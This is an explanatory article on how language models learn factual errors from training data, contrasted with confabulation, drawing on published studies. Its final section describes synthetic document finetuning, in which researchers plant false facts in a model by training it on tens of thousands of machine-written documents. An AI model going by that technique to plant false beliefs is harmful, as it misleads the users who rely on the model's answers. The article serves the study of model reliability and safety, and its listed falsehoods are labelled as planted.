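# Factual Errors That Language Models Learn from Training Data, and How Users Can Check Answers

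## What an error learned from training data is, and how it differs from hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of existing writing, such as web pages, books, encyclopedias and forum posts, and some of that writing is wrong. A learned error is a false statement that a model gives because its training text contained it. Many people would call this a hallucination, since they use the word for anything false that a chatbot presents as fact. But most discussion of hallucination is about answers that a model makes up, which have a different cause and need different checks.

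Suppose a user asks a model what year the bridge in a certain small town opened, and the correct answer is 1913. The user asks ten times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier replies cannot influence later ones. If the training text hardly mentions the bridge, the model may answer 1908, 1924, 1911, 1931 and so on, with equal confidence. An invented answer like this, which changes arbitrarily between attempts, is a confabulation. Suppose instead that a local history site misprinted the year as 1931, and travel guides and an encyclopedia copied the mistake. The model then answers 1931 all ten times because it learned the error from its training data. A user who checks the answer by asking again will catch the confabulation but accept the learned error.

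The bridge is imaginary, but researchers have published real examples of both kinds of error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. It replied that they may develop arthritis, a common but false belief. Lin and her colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning that a model gives it because people often write it. A learned error need not be a popular myth, though, because a single mistake about an obscure subject, like the misprint about the bridge, can be enough if most of the text on that subject repeats it.

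### From training text to answer

A model learns from a body of text called its training corpus. During training, the model repeatedly receives a stretch of this text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure doesn't mark sentences as true or false, so if most pages about the bridge give 1931, predicting 1931 succeeds even if that year is wrong. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and answer helpfully, a stage called post-training. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training removes some learned errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

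A model's memory is what it can state from training, without looking anything up. The term is loose, because the model has a tendency to continue certain texts in certain ways, which a question brings out, rather than a store of sentences with their sources attached.

When the model answers, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the model gives 60% to 1931, 30% to 1913 and 10% to 1924, those probabilities stay the same at temperature 1 and become about 78%, 20% and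 2% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the draw almost always yields 1931, even though the model gives the other two years a combined probability of 40%. Repeated answers are therefore informative only if the temperature is high enough for them to vary, and in most chatbots the user cannot see or change the setting.

Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages or other documents and gives them to the model to read before it answers. The answer can then come from the fetched text, from memory, or from both. An error copied from a fetched page is not a learned error, though it may look the same on the screen.

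### Competing definitions of hallucination

The older technical definition of hallucination, from work on summarising and translating texts, describes it as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". In those tasks the model is given a source text, so anyone can compare the output with it. A chatbot that answers from memory has no such source, and researchers disagree about what should replace it. Some compare the answer with the facts, others with the training corpus.

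Under the broad definition, a hallucination is any output that conflicts with the facts, so the misprinted bridge date counts as one. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, though they mention the narrower meaning as a common alternative. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) defines them as factually incorrect outputs.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), researchers at Meta, defend the narrow definition most explicitly in *HalluLens*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They separate hallucination from what they call factuality, the correctness of an answer measured against established knowledge. They count an answer as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the training data (an "extrinsic" hallucination) or with the text the user supplied (an "intrinsic" one). By this definition, an answer that some part of the training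 data supports is not a hallucination, even if it is false. They criticise two widely cited surveys for blurring this distinction and object that people often treat TruthfulQA as a hallucination benchmark when it measures factuality.

Their examples show that factual errors and hallucinations can occur separately. A model with training data up to September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 that answer is false, but it is not a hallucination, because it matches the training data. It is an outdated fact, a statement that was true when it was written but no longer is. Another model describes the collection of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, which is an extrinsic hallucination. In a third example, a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. A model that replies "Paris"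 is right about the world but has still hallucinated, because it contradicted the text it was supposed to use.

Researchers still differ in how they use the term "hallucination". Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, adopt Bang and colleagues' distinction, and one of the datasets they use counts a true statement as hallucinated if the supplied passage does not support it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, avoid the term because they consider it ambiguous, and use "error detection" instead.

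*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reserves "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the sampling. For example, a model asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from similar-looking errors with other causes. A model may be "consistently wrong as a result of being trained on erroneous data", as with common misconceptions; it may produce falsehoods in pursuit of a reward; or it may fail systematically at reasoning or generalisation. They consider it "unhelpful" to group all of these together as hallucination.

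Other papers have adopted their usage. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, for instance, uses "confabulation" for arbitrary or mutually inconsistent answers that a model gives without enough knowledge.

The distinction matters to Farquhar's group because their detector looks for inconsistent answers. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how much the meanings vary. If a model has learned a falsehood well, the meanings don't vary. The group's blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (OATML, 2024), lists a model that has learned an incorrect "set of facts" among the cases the method will miss. Farquhar said in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024) that if a model "makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't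 catch that".

The choice of definition changes what a hallucination rate measures. A model that invents nothing but repeats every misconception on the web has a rate of zero if only invented claims count as hallucinations, but its rate could be high if learned errors count too. A developer who advertises a low hallucination rate may be using either definition.

The remedies also differ. Bang and colleagues point out that training a model to decline when it is uncertain reduces hallucination as they define it but adds no knowledge, whereas correcting factual errors requires better information, for example from retrieval. A model that has firmly learned that the bridge opened in 1931 is not uncertain, so this training would not lead it to decline.

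Theoretical work can also leave out learned errors. Kalai and colleagues assume a corpus without errors when they prove that certain hallucinations must arise in training. Under that assumption, the broad and narrow definitions cover the same factual mistakes, because entirely true text can't support a false statement. They list copying mistakes from real, flawed corpora as a separate cause, "garbage in, garbage out", but they don't analyze it formally and say only that it may raise error rates further.

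The narrow definition is useful to people who build models and know what went into them. It is much less useful to everyone else, because nobody outside the company can inspect the corpus, and a corpus that includes much of the web probably contains some support for almost any claim. Even Bang and colleagues have to use Wikipedia as a stand-in for their test models' training data. A person reading a chatbot's answer can check whether it is true but can rarely find out whether a page in the training text supported it.

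### Six ways to get a fact wrong

A user checking an answer needs to know which check would reveal which kind of error. The table lists six kinds. The columns on repetition and rewording describe tendencies, and every row has exceptions.

| Kind of error | Origin | Same question again | Question reworded | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned error | The training text contained the false statement | Usually the same wrong answer | Usually the same wrong answer | A primary source, or another source that does not derive from the text with the mistake |
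| Invented answer (confabulation) | The model lacks the fact and fills the gap | Answers usually differ | Answers usually differ | Asking several times; searching for the person, paper or product named |
| Outdated fact | The training text was true when written | Usually the same answer | Usually the same, unless the wording stresses the present date | A recent, dated source |
| Error despite stored knowledge | The model has learned the right answer, but the question does not bring it out | Can vary or stay the same | The right answer may appear | Rewording, or letting the model reason first; then an outside source to settle which answer is right |
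| Error copied from a retrieved page | A page that the system fetched contains the mistake | The same while the system fetches the same page | Can change with the search results | Opening the page and comparing it with an independent source |
| Faulty reasoning | The model miscounts, miscalculates or draws a wrong conclusion | Can vary or stay the same | Can vary or stay the same | Redoing the steps, by hand or with a calculator |

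Faulty reasoning is a separate category from errors learned from training data. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, but the correct product is 152,643. Lin and colleagues contrast this error with an imitative falsehood, because the model had failed to learn multiplication rather than picked up a false product from the web.

Kalai and colleagues report that in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the word DEEPSEEK contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. Every answer was wrong, so taking the most frequent one would not have helped. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

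The row on stored knowledge covers wrong answers from a model that has stored the right answer and has not learned a false one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could produce it on request. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable replies were correct on either of two tasks: continuing the original passage from just before the answer, or answering a direct question when given the same part of the passage. To count as knowing the fact, the model had to pass the same mark on each of four ordinary questions, two in each direction and all phrased differently. For example, a model may be able to complete the sentence that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when someone asks which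 famous band played its first gig there.

By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written-out reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. When the models reasoned first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not produce directly. Wikipedia is probably the text such models have learned best, so the stored share is likely to be smaller for obscure topics. Even so, a wrong answer from a leading model is weak evidence that its training text was wrong on that point, because the text often contained the right statement too.

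Simhi and colleagues combine this distinction with a second one, how certain the model is, which can be measured, for instance, by the probability it gives its answer. They tested three smaller models on two collections of trivia questions. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked plainly, then changed the setting of the prompt until the model erred. To check that these errors differed from errors caused by ignorance, they altered the model's internal activity in a way that should help only if the right answer was already stored. This reduced the errors made despite knowledge by as much as 22%, but the improvement was less than 8% where the model had never shown the knowledge.

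Some of the errors that models made despite knowing the right answer came with high certainty, and these were more consistent across prompts than other errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had also described such high-certainty errors. When a model does not know the right answer but is certain of a wrong one, Simhi and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised incorrect information or may be confidently fabricating. The model's certainty cannot be used to distinguish between these two causes.

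An error can fit more than one row. If a corpus contains both 1913 and 1931 for the bridge, a model trained on it may learn both dates and give the true or the false one depending on how the question is worded. The false date is then both a learned error and an error despite stored knowledge.

### Why a repeated answer does not prove its cause

Tan and colleagues call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it consistently across repeated samples. They take the model's answer at temperature zero and draw fifteen more at temperature 0.5. The error is self-consistent if the first answer is wrong and all sixteen mean the same thing, judged by whether each implies the others. This test is strict, since a model that gives the same wrong answer with 95% probability on each draw will produce fifteen matching draws only about 46% of the time (0.95 to the fifteenth power). The definition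 does not specify a cause. Tan and colleagues suggest that such errors may come from misconceptions in the training data or from biases that arise in later training, and they call for controlled experiments to find out.

A wrong answer that stays the same each time the question is asked can therefore have several causes. The model may have learned the error from its training data, or learned a fact that is now outdated. The system may fetch the same incorrect page every time, or the model may answer wrongly with high certainty even though it has stored the correct answer. At a low enough temperature, even a pure guess can be repeated consistently.

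Agreement between different models also cannot show whether an error was learned from training data. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected nearly 200,000 answers to programming questions from five models made by four companies and looked for references to software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers download by name. All five models named the same 104 packages that did not exist. Common habits in naming software could lead five models to the same guess without any of them having read it, but the names could also have come from training text. An earlier version of the study listed 127 such names, but 26 of those were legitimate terms used in code that differed from the name of the package. At least 23 names that the models suggested had once belonged to real, malicious packages, since removed, and text about those may well have been in the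 training data.

If a model gives different answers to the same question, that is a good reason to distrust them, but it does not show that the model invented them. If half the training pages about a bridge give its date as 1913 and half give 1931, the model may alternate between the two. The wrong date will then look like a confabulation, although it came from the training text.

Even if a model repeats an error, that does not show it learned the error from its training text. Lin and colleagues wrote many of their questions to trip up GPT-3, so its failures might have reflected odd phrasing. To check this, they tested a separate family of models trained on similar text and found that its larger models also did worse than its smaller ones. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, the larger models did better. Paraphrasing the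 original questions changed the scores little. These results suggest that the models were imitating their training text, but Lin and colleagues concede that weaknesses related to a question's meaning are harder to rule out than those related to its form. Direct evidence requires finding the false statement in the training text or training a model on text whose errors are known in advance.

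## Theory and small models trained from scratch: when a repeated error is learned

Someone who trains a small model from scratch chooses every sentence in its corpus, and so knows which errors the corpus contains and how often each appears. Theory predicts that if two competing answers are distinguished only by how often they appear in the corpus, the model should give each about as often as it appears there, whether or not it is true.

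### Why prediction rewards the common answer

The prediction follows from the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training minimises. For each token in the text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is close to zero when the probability is near one and grows large as the probability approaches zero. Kalai and colleagues write the average penalty as E[−log p̂(x)], where x is a text drawn from the training distribution p, and p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives it. The average is lowest when p̂ equals p, that is, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, including the frequencies of errors.

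Suppose that 70% of the passages that date the bridge give 1931, the misprint, and 30% give 1913. A model that assigns those same probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that assigns 99% to the true date and 1% to the misprint has an average penalty of 3.23, because 70% of the passages give the year it treats as very unlikely. Further training on this corpus would raise the probability that the second model assigns to the misprint.

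Sampling at a low temperature makes the more common answer come up even more often. At temperature 0.5, the false answer comes up 84% of the time instead of 70%, and fifteen samples all agree on it about 8% of the time. If the false answer has a 95% share of the passages, it comes up 99.7% of the time, and all fifteen samples agree on it about 96% of the time. It needs a share of roughly 82% for a 50% chance of complete agreement. Tan and colleagues' test for self-consistent errors uses these settings, so it would usually detect the 95% error and miss the 70% one, although the model learned both in the same way.

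These figures assume that the model matches the corpus exactly and that the question's wording favours neither date. Post-training can also change the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's graphs for GPT-4, which show that the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and less closely afterwards.

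### Errors from clean text, and facts seen once

To prove that errors arise even from entirely true text, Kalai and colleagues link writing to an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Their imagined test for this task mixes true statements and randomly chosen plausible falsehoods in equal parts. Any language model can take it, if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. The proof shows that a model that does badly on the test must also write falsehoods:

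err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model produces an error, err_iiv is the share of test statements it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them. If that gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, so ordinary training tends to close it.

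A system can escape the bound by being badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, models that have not yet gone through post-training.

Their best-known result applies this reasoning to arbitrary facts, which no pattern would allow a model to work out. It uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

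err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. As a rule of thumb, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower that figure a little. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%.

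A model can memorise a birthday from a single mention. Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the corpus, matter because they can be used to estimate how many facts the corpus leaves out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist has seen many species only once, there are probably many more they have not seen at all. Similarly, a corpus with many singletons probably lacks many other facts, and a calibrated model makes its errors on those.

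Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of this bound in 2024. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) restates it, calling the singleton rate the "monofact rate". *Innovation* (2026) separates the earlier result's claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate if the facts missing from its corpus carry enough probability from its claim that the hallucination rate is then roughly equal to that probability. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of facts seen once increased from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases but worsened calibration.

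The theorem does not cover the misprint, because its proof assumes error-free text. Repetition lowers the singleton rate whether the repeated statement is true or false. If a corpus gave the opening date of every bridge a hundred times, and every date was wrong, its singleton rate would be zero and the bound would not imply any errors. Yet a model that learned this text perfectly would be wrong about every bridge. Repetition reduces the errors the theorem describes, because it leaves fewer gaps to fill with guesses, but it also causes models to learn the false statements that are repeated.

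### When truth and error are equally common

When a corpus contains the true and the false answer equally often, training might still favour the truth. Correct solutions to mathematical problems all follow the same rules, but a model would have to memorise scattered mistakes one by one because they have no pattern. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training models on contradictory mathematics.

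The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, for example 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, where the answer should be 2x + 15. In the other version, a single false rule produced every error in problems of the same type, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error generator could have produced:

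share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in this corpus scores 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors: share of correct solution | Random errors: pairwise test | One false rule: share of correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
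| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, a modest preference for truth. On a second corpus, which did not pair a right and a wrong solution to each problem, a model of the same size gave 59.4%, and the preference appeared from 12 million parameters upwards. The low figures for the smallest models do not mean that they preferred wrong solutions, because a 3.5-million-parameter model that Krestnikov trained on a related corpus with no errors still gave about a third of the measured probability to wrong solutions it had never seen. At 86 million parameters, that share was only 0.3%.

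When the false solutions followed a single rule, the models did not favor correct solutions at any size. The correct solutions' share was 43.5% to 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average and shorter texts tend to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was 46.7% to 49.3%.

The pairwise test in the table is the usual measure, and it suggests a far stronger preference for correct solutions than the full share does. It measures how often the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions to a problem are wrong, but not which of twelve possible mistakes the corpus contains. It gives 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each mistake. The correct solution then wins every pairwise comparison, even though the wrong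 solutions together have the same probability. At 86 million parameters, the full share was 9 points above chance and the pairwise score was 37 points above chance.

This problem invalidated much of the paper's first version. Krestnikov had argued that training favours truth because truth compresses better, so a model should reject a false system more strongly the more complicated it is. The evidence came from pairwise comparisons. When two false rules replaced one, the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, but the full share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In another experiment, a false rule changed the result of a multiplication using a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. As the table grew, the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured only against the error in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every error the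 rule could have produced. Krestnikov withdrew the claim about complexity, as well as the claims that consistent errors push the correct answer below chance and that the preference for truth appears at every model size.

The simplest rule in the multiplication experiment is an exception to the main finding. It adds the same constant to the first product in every problem and leaves the rest of the solution correct. The models still gave the correct solution 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Consistency alone therefore does not guarantee that a model will give an error as much probability as the correct solution. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

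Krestnikov also trained larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on a corpus in which each text was equally likely to be correct or wrong. The correct solution's share was 54.5% to 56.8% when the errors were random and 49.3% to 50.7% when they followed a single false rule. In another condition, one digit in the problem determined which of ten wrong amounts the corpus added to the product, so a model could learn to predict the error. The correct solution's share then fell to between 43% and 45%. The models may have moved towards the false system, or they may only have become less sure of the right answer. They still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the particular wrong one used in the corpus.

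A common misconception often resembles the false rule more than the random errors, because it fits with other things that the same people believe. The bridge's misprint is different, because a model could not predict either 1931 or 1913 from other facts about the bridge. The correct date doesn't have the advantage that correct mathematics gains from following general rules, so how often each date appears in the training data is likely to matter more.

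### How much repetition counts

Krestnikov's experiments with unequal shares support this. When a consistent false rule accounted for 60% of the solutions, the smallest model rated the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is a fair measure here because each problem had only one possible false solution.

Scattered errors had less effect. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one made up 20% of the text, but an 86-million-parameter model assigned it 36.1% of the probability. If this carries over to ordinary facts, four websites that each give a different wrong date for the bridge would do less damage than four that copy the same wrong date.

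Studies of models trained on real text also find that models recall frequent facts better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo, an open model, through its training. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it correctly was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Because the frequency scale is logarithmic, going from ten mentions to a hundred helps about as much as going from a hundred to a thousand. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that small models answered questions more accurately when more training documents contained the answer. *LMEnt* (2025) also found better recall of frequent facts, but its models kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training, so the number of mentions does not fully determine what a finished model remembers.

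All three studies measured how well models recall correct answers. Applying the result to falsehoods is an inference, though a reasonable one, because the training loss is computed the same way for true and false statements.

### How a model can track truth

Real documents contain clues to their own reliability, which a model may learn to use. A page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear with true ones, and false statements with false ones. A model that detects a falsehood early in a document can then better predict the rest.

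They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the labelled events were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%. This is only indirect evidence about misinformation, because labels of this kind record whether an event happened according to the article, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count as a "false" event.

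Ravfogel and colleagues then built a toy corpus with the same property. Each training example contained two subjects, each with an attribute, such as a country and its capital. In most examples both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model can predict the second attribute better if it can tell which kind of example it is. This reduces its prediction loss by at most one bit per example, when half the examples are correct, and by only about 0.08 bits when 99% are correct.

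Even that small benefit was enough for a single-layer model to develop a linear truth encoding, meaning that a flat boundary could separate its internal activity on true examples from its activity on false ones. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training examples, and the encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The model compares the attribute in the text with the one it memorised. If they match, parts of the internal signal cancel out. Rescaling the signal to a fixed size then strengthens what remains, which makes the next prediction more confident. If they do not match, the next prediction is less certain.

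Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, showed a related effect. It gave the correct ending of a sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also raised the probability of the correct answer by shifting the model's internal activity in the direction associated with true statements.

This ability offers little protection against a learned error. In the toy corpus, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that appears with it most often, and false attributes vary at random. If most of the text about the bridge gives 1931, the same mechanism would treat 1931 as true and 1913 as a sign that a page is unreliable.

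### Whether the apparent source matters

A model might also give more weight to text that looks reliable. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles. They further trained an existing model, LLaMA 2 7B, on equal numbers of biographies in the two styles being compared, and checked which version it gave the higher probability. It favoured details from newspaper-style text over novel-style text in 63.9% of comparisons, and over social-media-style text in 60.7%. It favoured well-spelled text over badly spelled text in 59.5%.

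Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour features of texts that usually agree with other texts. To test this, they added invented newspaper names to the biographies and made one group of newspapers agree with most of the other text. The model came to favour that group, even on people the rest of the corpus didn't mention. The researchers also removed the model's preference for newspaper style over novel style by making both agree with other texts equally often, and reversed it by making novels agree more often.

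Models can pick up such cues from meaningless labels too. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) put one random string of letters in front of definitions that fitted the rest of the training data and another in front of definitions that contradicted it. In a second round of training, the model absorbed new definitions more fully when they carried the reliable label. The effect was small, but it also appeared in models trained from scratch. On a more direct test of what the model had absorbed, definitions with a label the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable one, a result that remains unexplained. *Taken out of context* (2023) used two fictitious news sources that disagreed about a set of chatbots, and the models learned to give the answer from whichever source had matched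 the other training examples more often.

In all these experiments, a reliable source is one that agrees with the rest of the corpus. This helps a model disregard a single unreliable source that contradicts the others, but it would strengthen an error that carefully written encyclopedias and travel guides have copied from one another. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repetition can also outweigh the apparent source when a model is given documents along with a question.

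### From toy corpora to the web

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and his results would be hard to extend to them for several reasons. His largest models had 3.08 billion parameters and were trained on an amount of text less than half the size of their corpus. A model's design may also matter, as well as its size. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design barely favoured the truth over random errors (51.2%), while a model of about the same size with a newer design reached 56.8%.

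Krestnikov's measure also fails on most ordinary text, because nobody can list every false version of a sentence. He tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs containing a single name, where each name had an average of 2,764 possible substitutes. Even a model trained on unaltered paragraphs gave the correct name only 5.6% of the probability, so its score could not show whether it preferred the truth. One of his other results did hold on Wikipedia. When he replaced names consistently in half the training text, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", models did not favour the original paragraphs over the altered ones.

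The toy corpora also simplify how errors arise. Ravfogel and colleagues drew false answers uniformly at random, whereas people tend to make the same few mistakes. Li and colleagues used invented biographies and a model that had already finished its main training, and they did not test whether the same preferences form during that training. None of the experiments with contradictory corpora included the post-training that turns a base model into a chatbot, so they can show that training on text is enough to produce a learned error, but not how many such errors survive in a chatbot. Experiments that plant false facts in much larger models, or count the errors that models of different sizes repeat, come closer to answering that question.

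## Planting false facts: whether a trained model defends them

Researchers can plant a false fact in a large model, usually through synthetic document finetuning. They take a finished chat model and train it further on machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat the false fact as true. If the model answers correctly before this training and wrongly afterwards, the planted text caused the error.

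Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, reported that finetuning a model on synthetic documents could insert all but the most implausible beliefs. They did this safety research at the AI company Anthropic. One possible use is to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. They treat a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves as if the claim were true, which does not require it to have beliefs like a person's.

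A few direct questions cannot show how far a planted belief reaches, because a model that had only memorised a sentence could repeat it when asked. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran harder tests, checking whether a model used the false fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity on things it had learned normally.

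### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues planted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact was true, including background, supporting arguments and consequences. A language model then turned this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because a model trained only on the planted documents kept bringing up the false fact in answers to unrelated questions.

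The 24 facts fell into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Facts | What the model had learned before | Example of a planted falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | 5 | Nothing about the event | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days, and the tariffs never took effect |
| Event before the training data ends | 5 | What really happened | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, by 52% to 48% |
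| Subtle | 5 | General knowledge that conflicts with the claim on close inspection | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
| Egregious | 9 | Basic knowledge that plainly contradicts the claim | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

One of the egregious planted falsehoods was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C), and use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

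For comparison, the researchers tried two other ways of giving the same model a false fact. The first was a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts. They had another model write 20 persuasive versions and used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, a technique that alters the parameters thought to store a fact. A separate model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one. The results exclude answers that didn't clearly fit either.

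### Using the falsehood in other tasks

Some tasks involved the planted fact without asking about it. The researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what a bakery spends on equipment maintenance. The maintenance estimate depends on the fact only indirectly, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. In a sample answer that Slocum and colleagues published, the model based its estimate on cakes baking at 450°F.

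Models trained on the documents used most of the planted facts in such tasks, though they used egregious ones less. The persuasive system prompt worked about as well as this training, and AlphaEdit mostly failed. The false facts sometimes affected answers to distantly related questions. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Another model had learned the false claim that traders unconsciously favour prices in the ratios of the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include more psychology, it recommended psychology courses and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering the effect.

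When the researchers trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead of on varied documents, it answered direct questions much as the earlier model did but used the false fact far less in related tasks. So if websites copy an error from one another almost word for word, a model trained on them may repeat the error but seldom reason from it. The planted documents were all in English, yet the models gave the false answers just as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

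### Challenging the model

A user who doubts an answer might warn the model that it could be wrong. Slocum and colleagues gave a strong version of this warning, telling the model that its trainers had just taught it something false and asking it to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They report that models trained on the documents gave the false answer only slightly less often, though they plot the rates without giving figures. The model trained on the Kansas story still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. A model that had the story only in its system prompt now answered correctly that voters had rejected the amendment.

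The researchers also showed each model a text containing its planted falsehood and asked what was wrong with it. The trained models usually missed the falsehood unless it was one of the least plausible. The Kansas model was told that a different model with false beliefs had written the text. It raised a muddled objection about whether a six-week abortion ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed. The model with the false story in its prompt identified the error and correctly said that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

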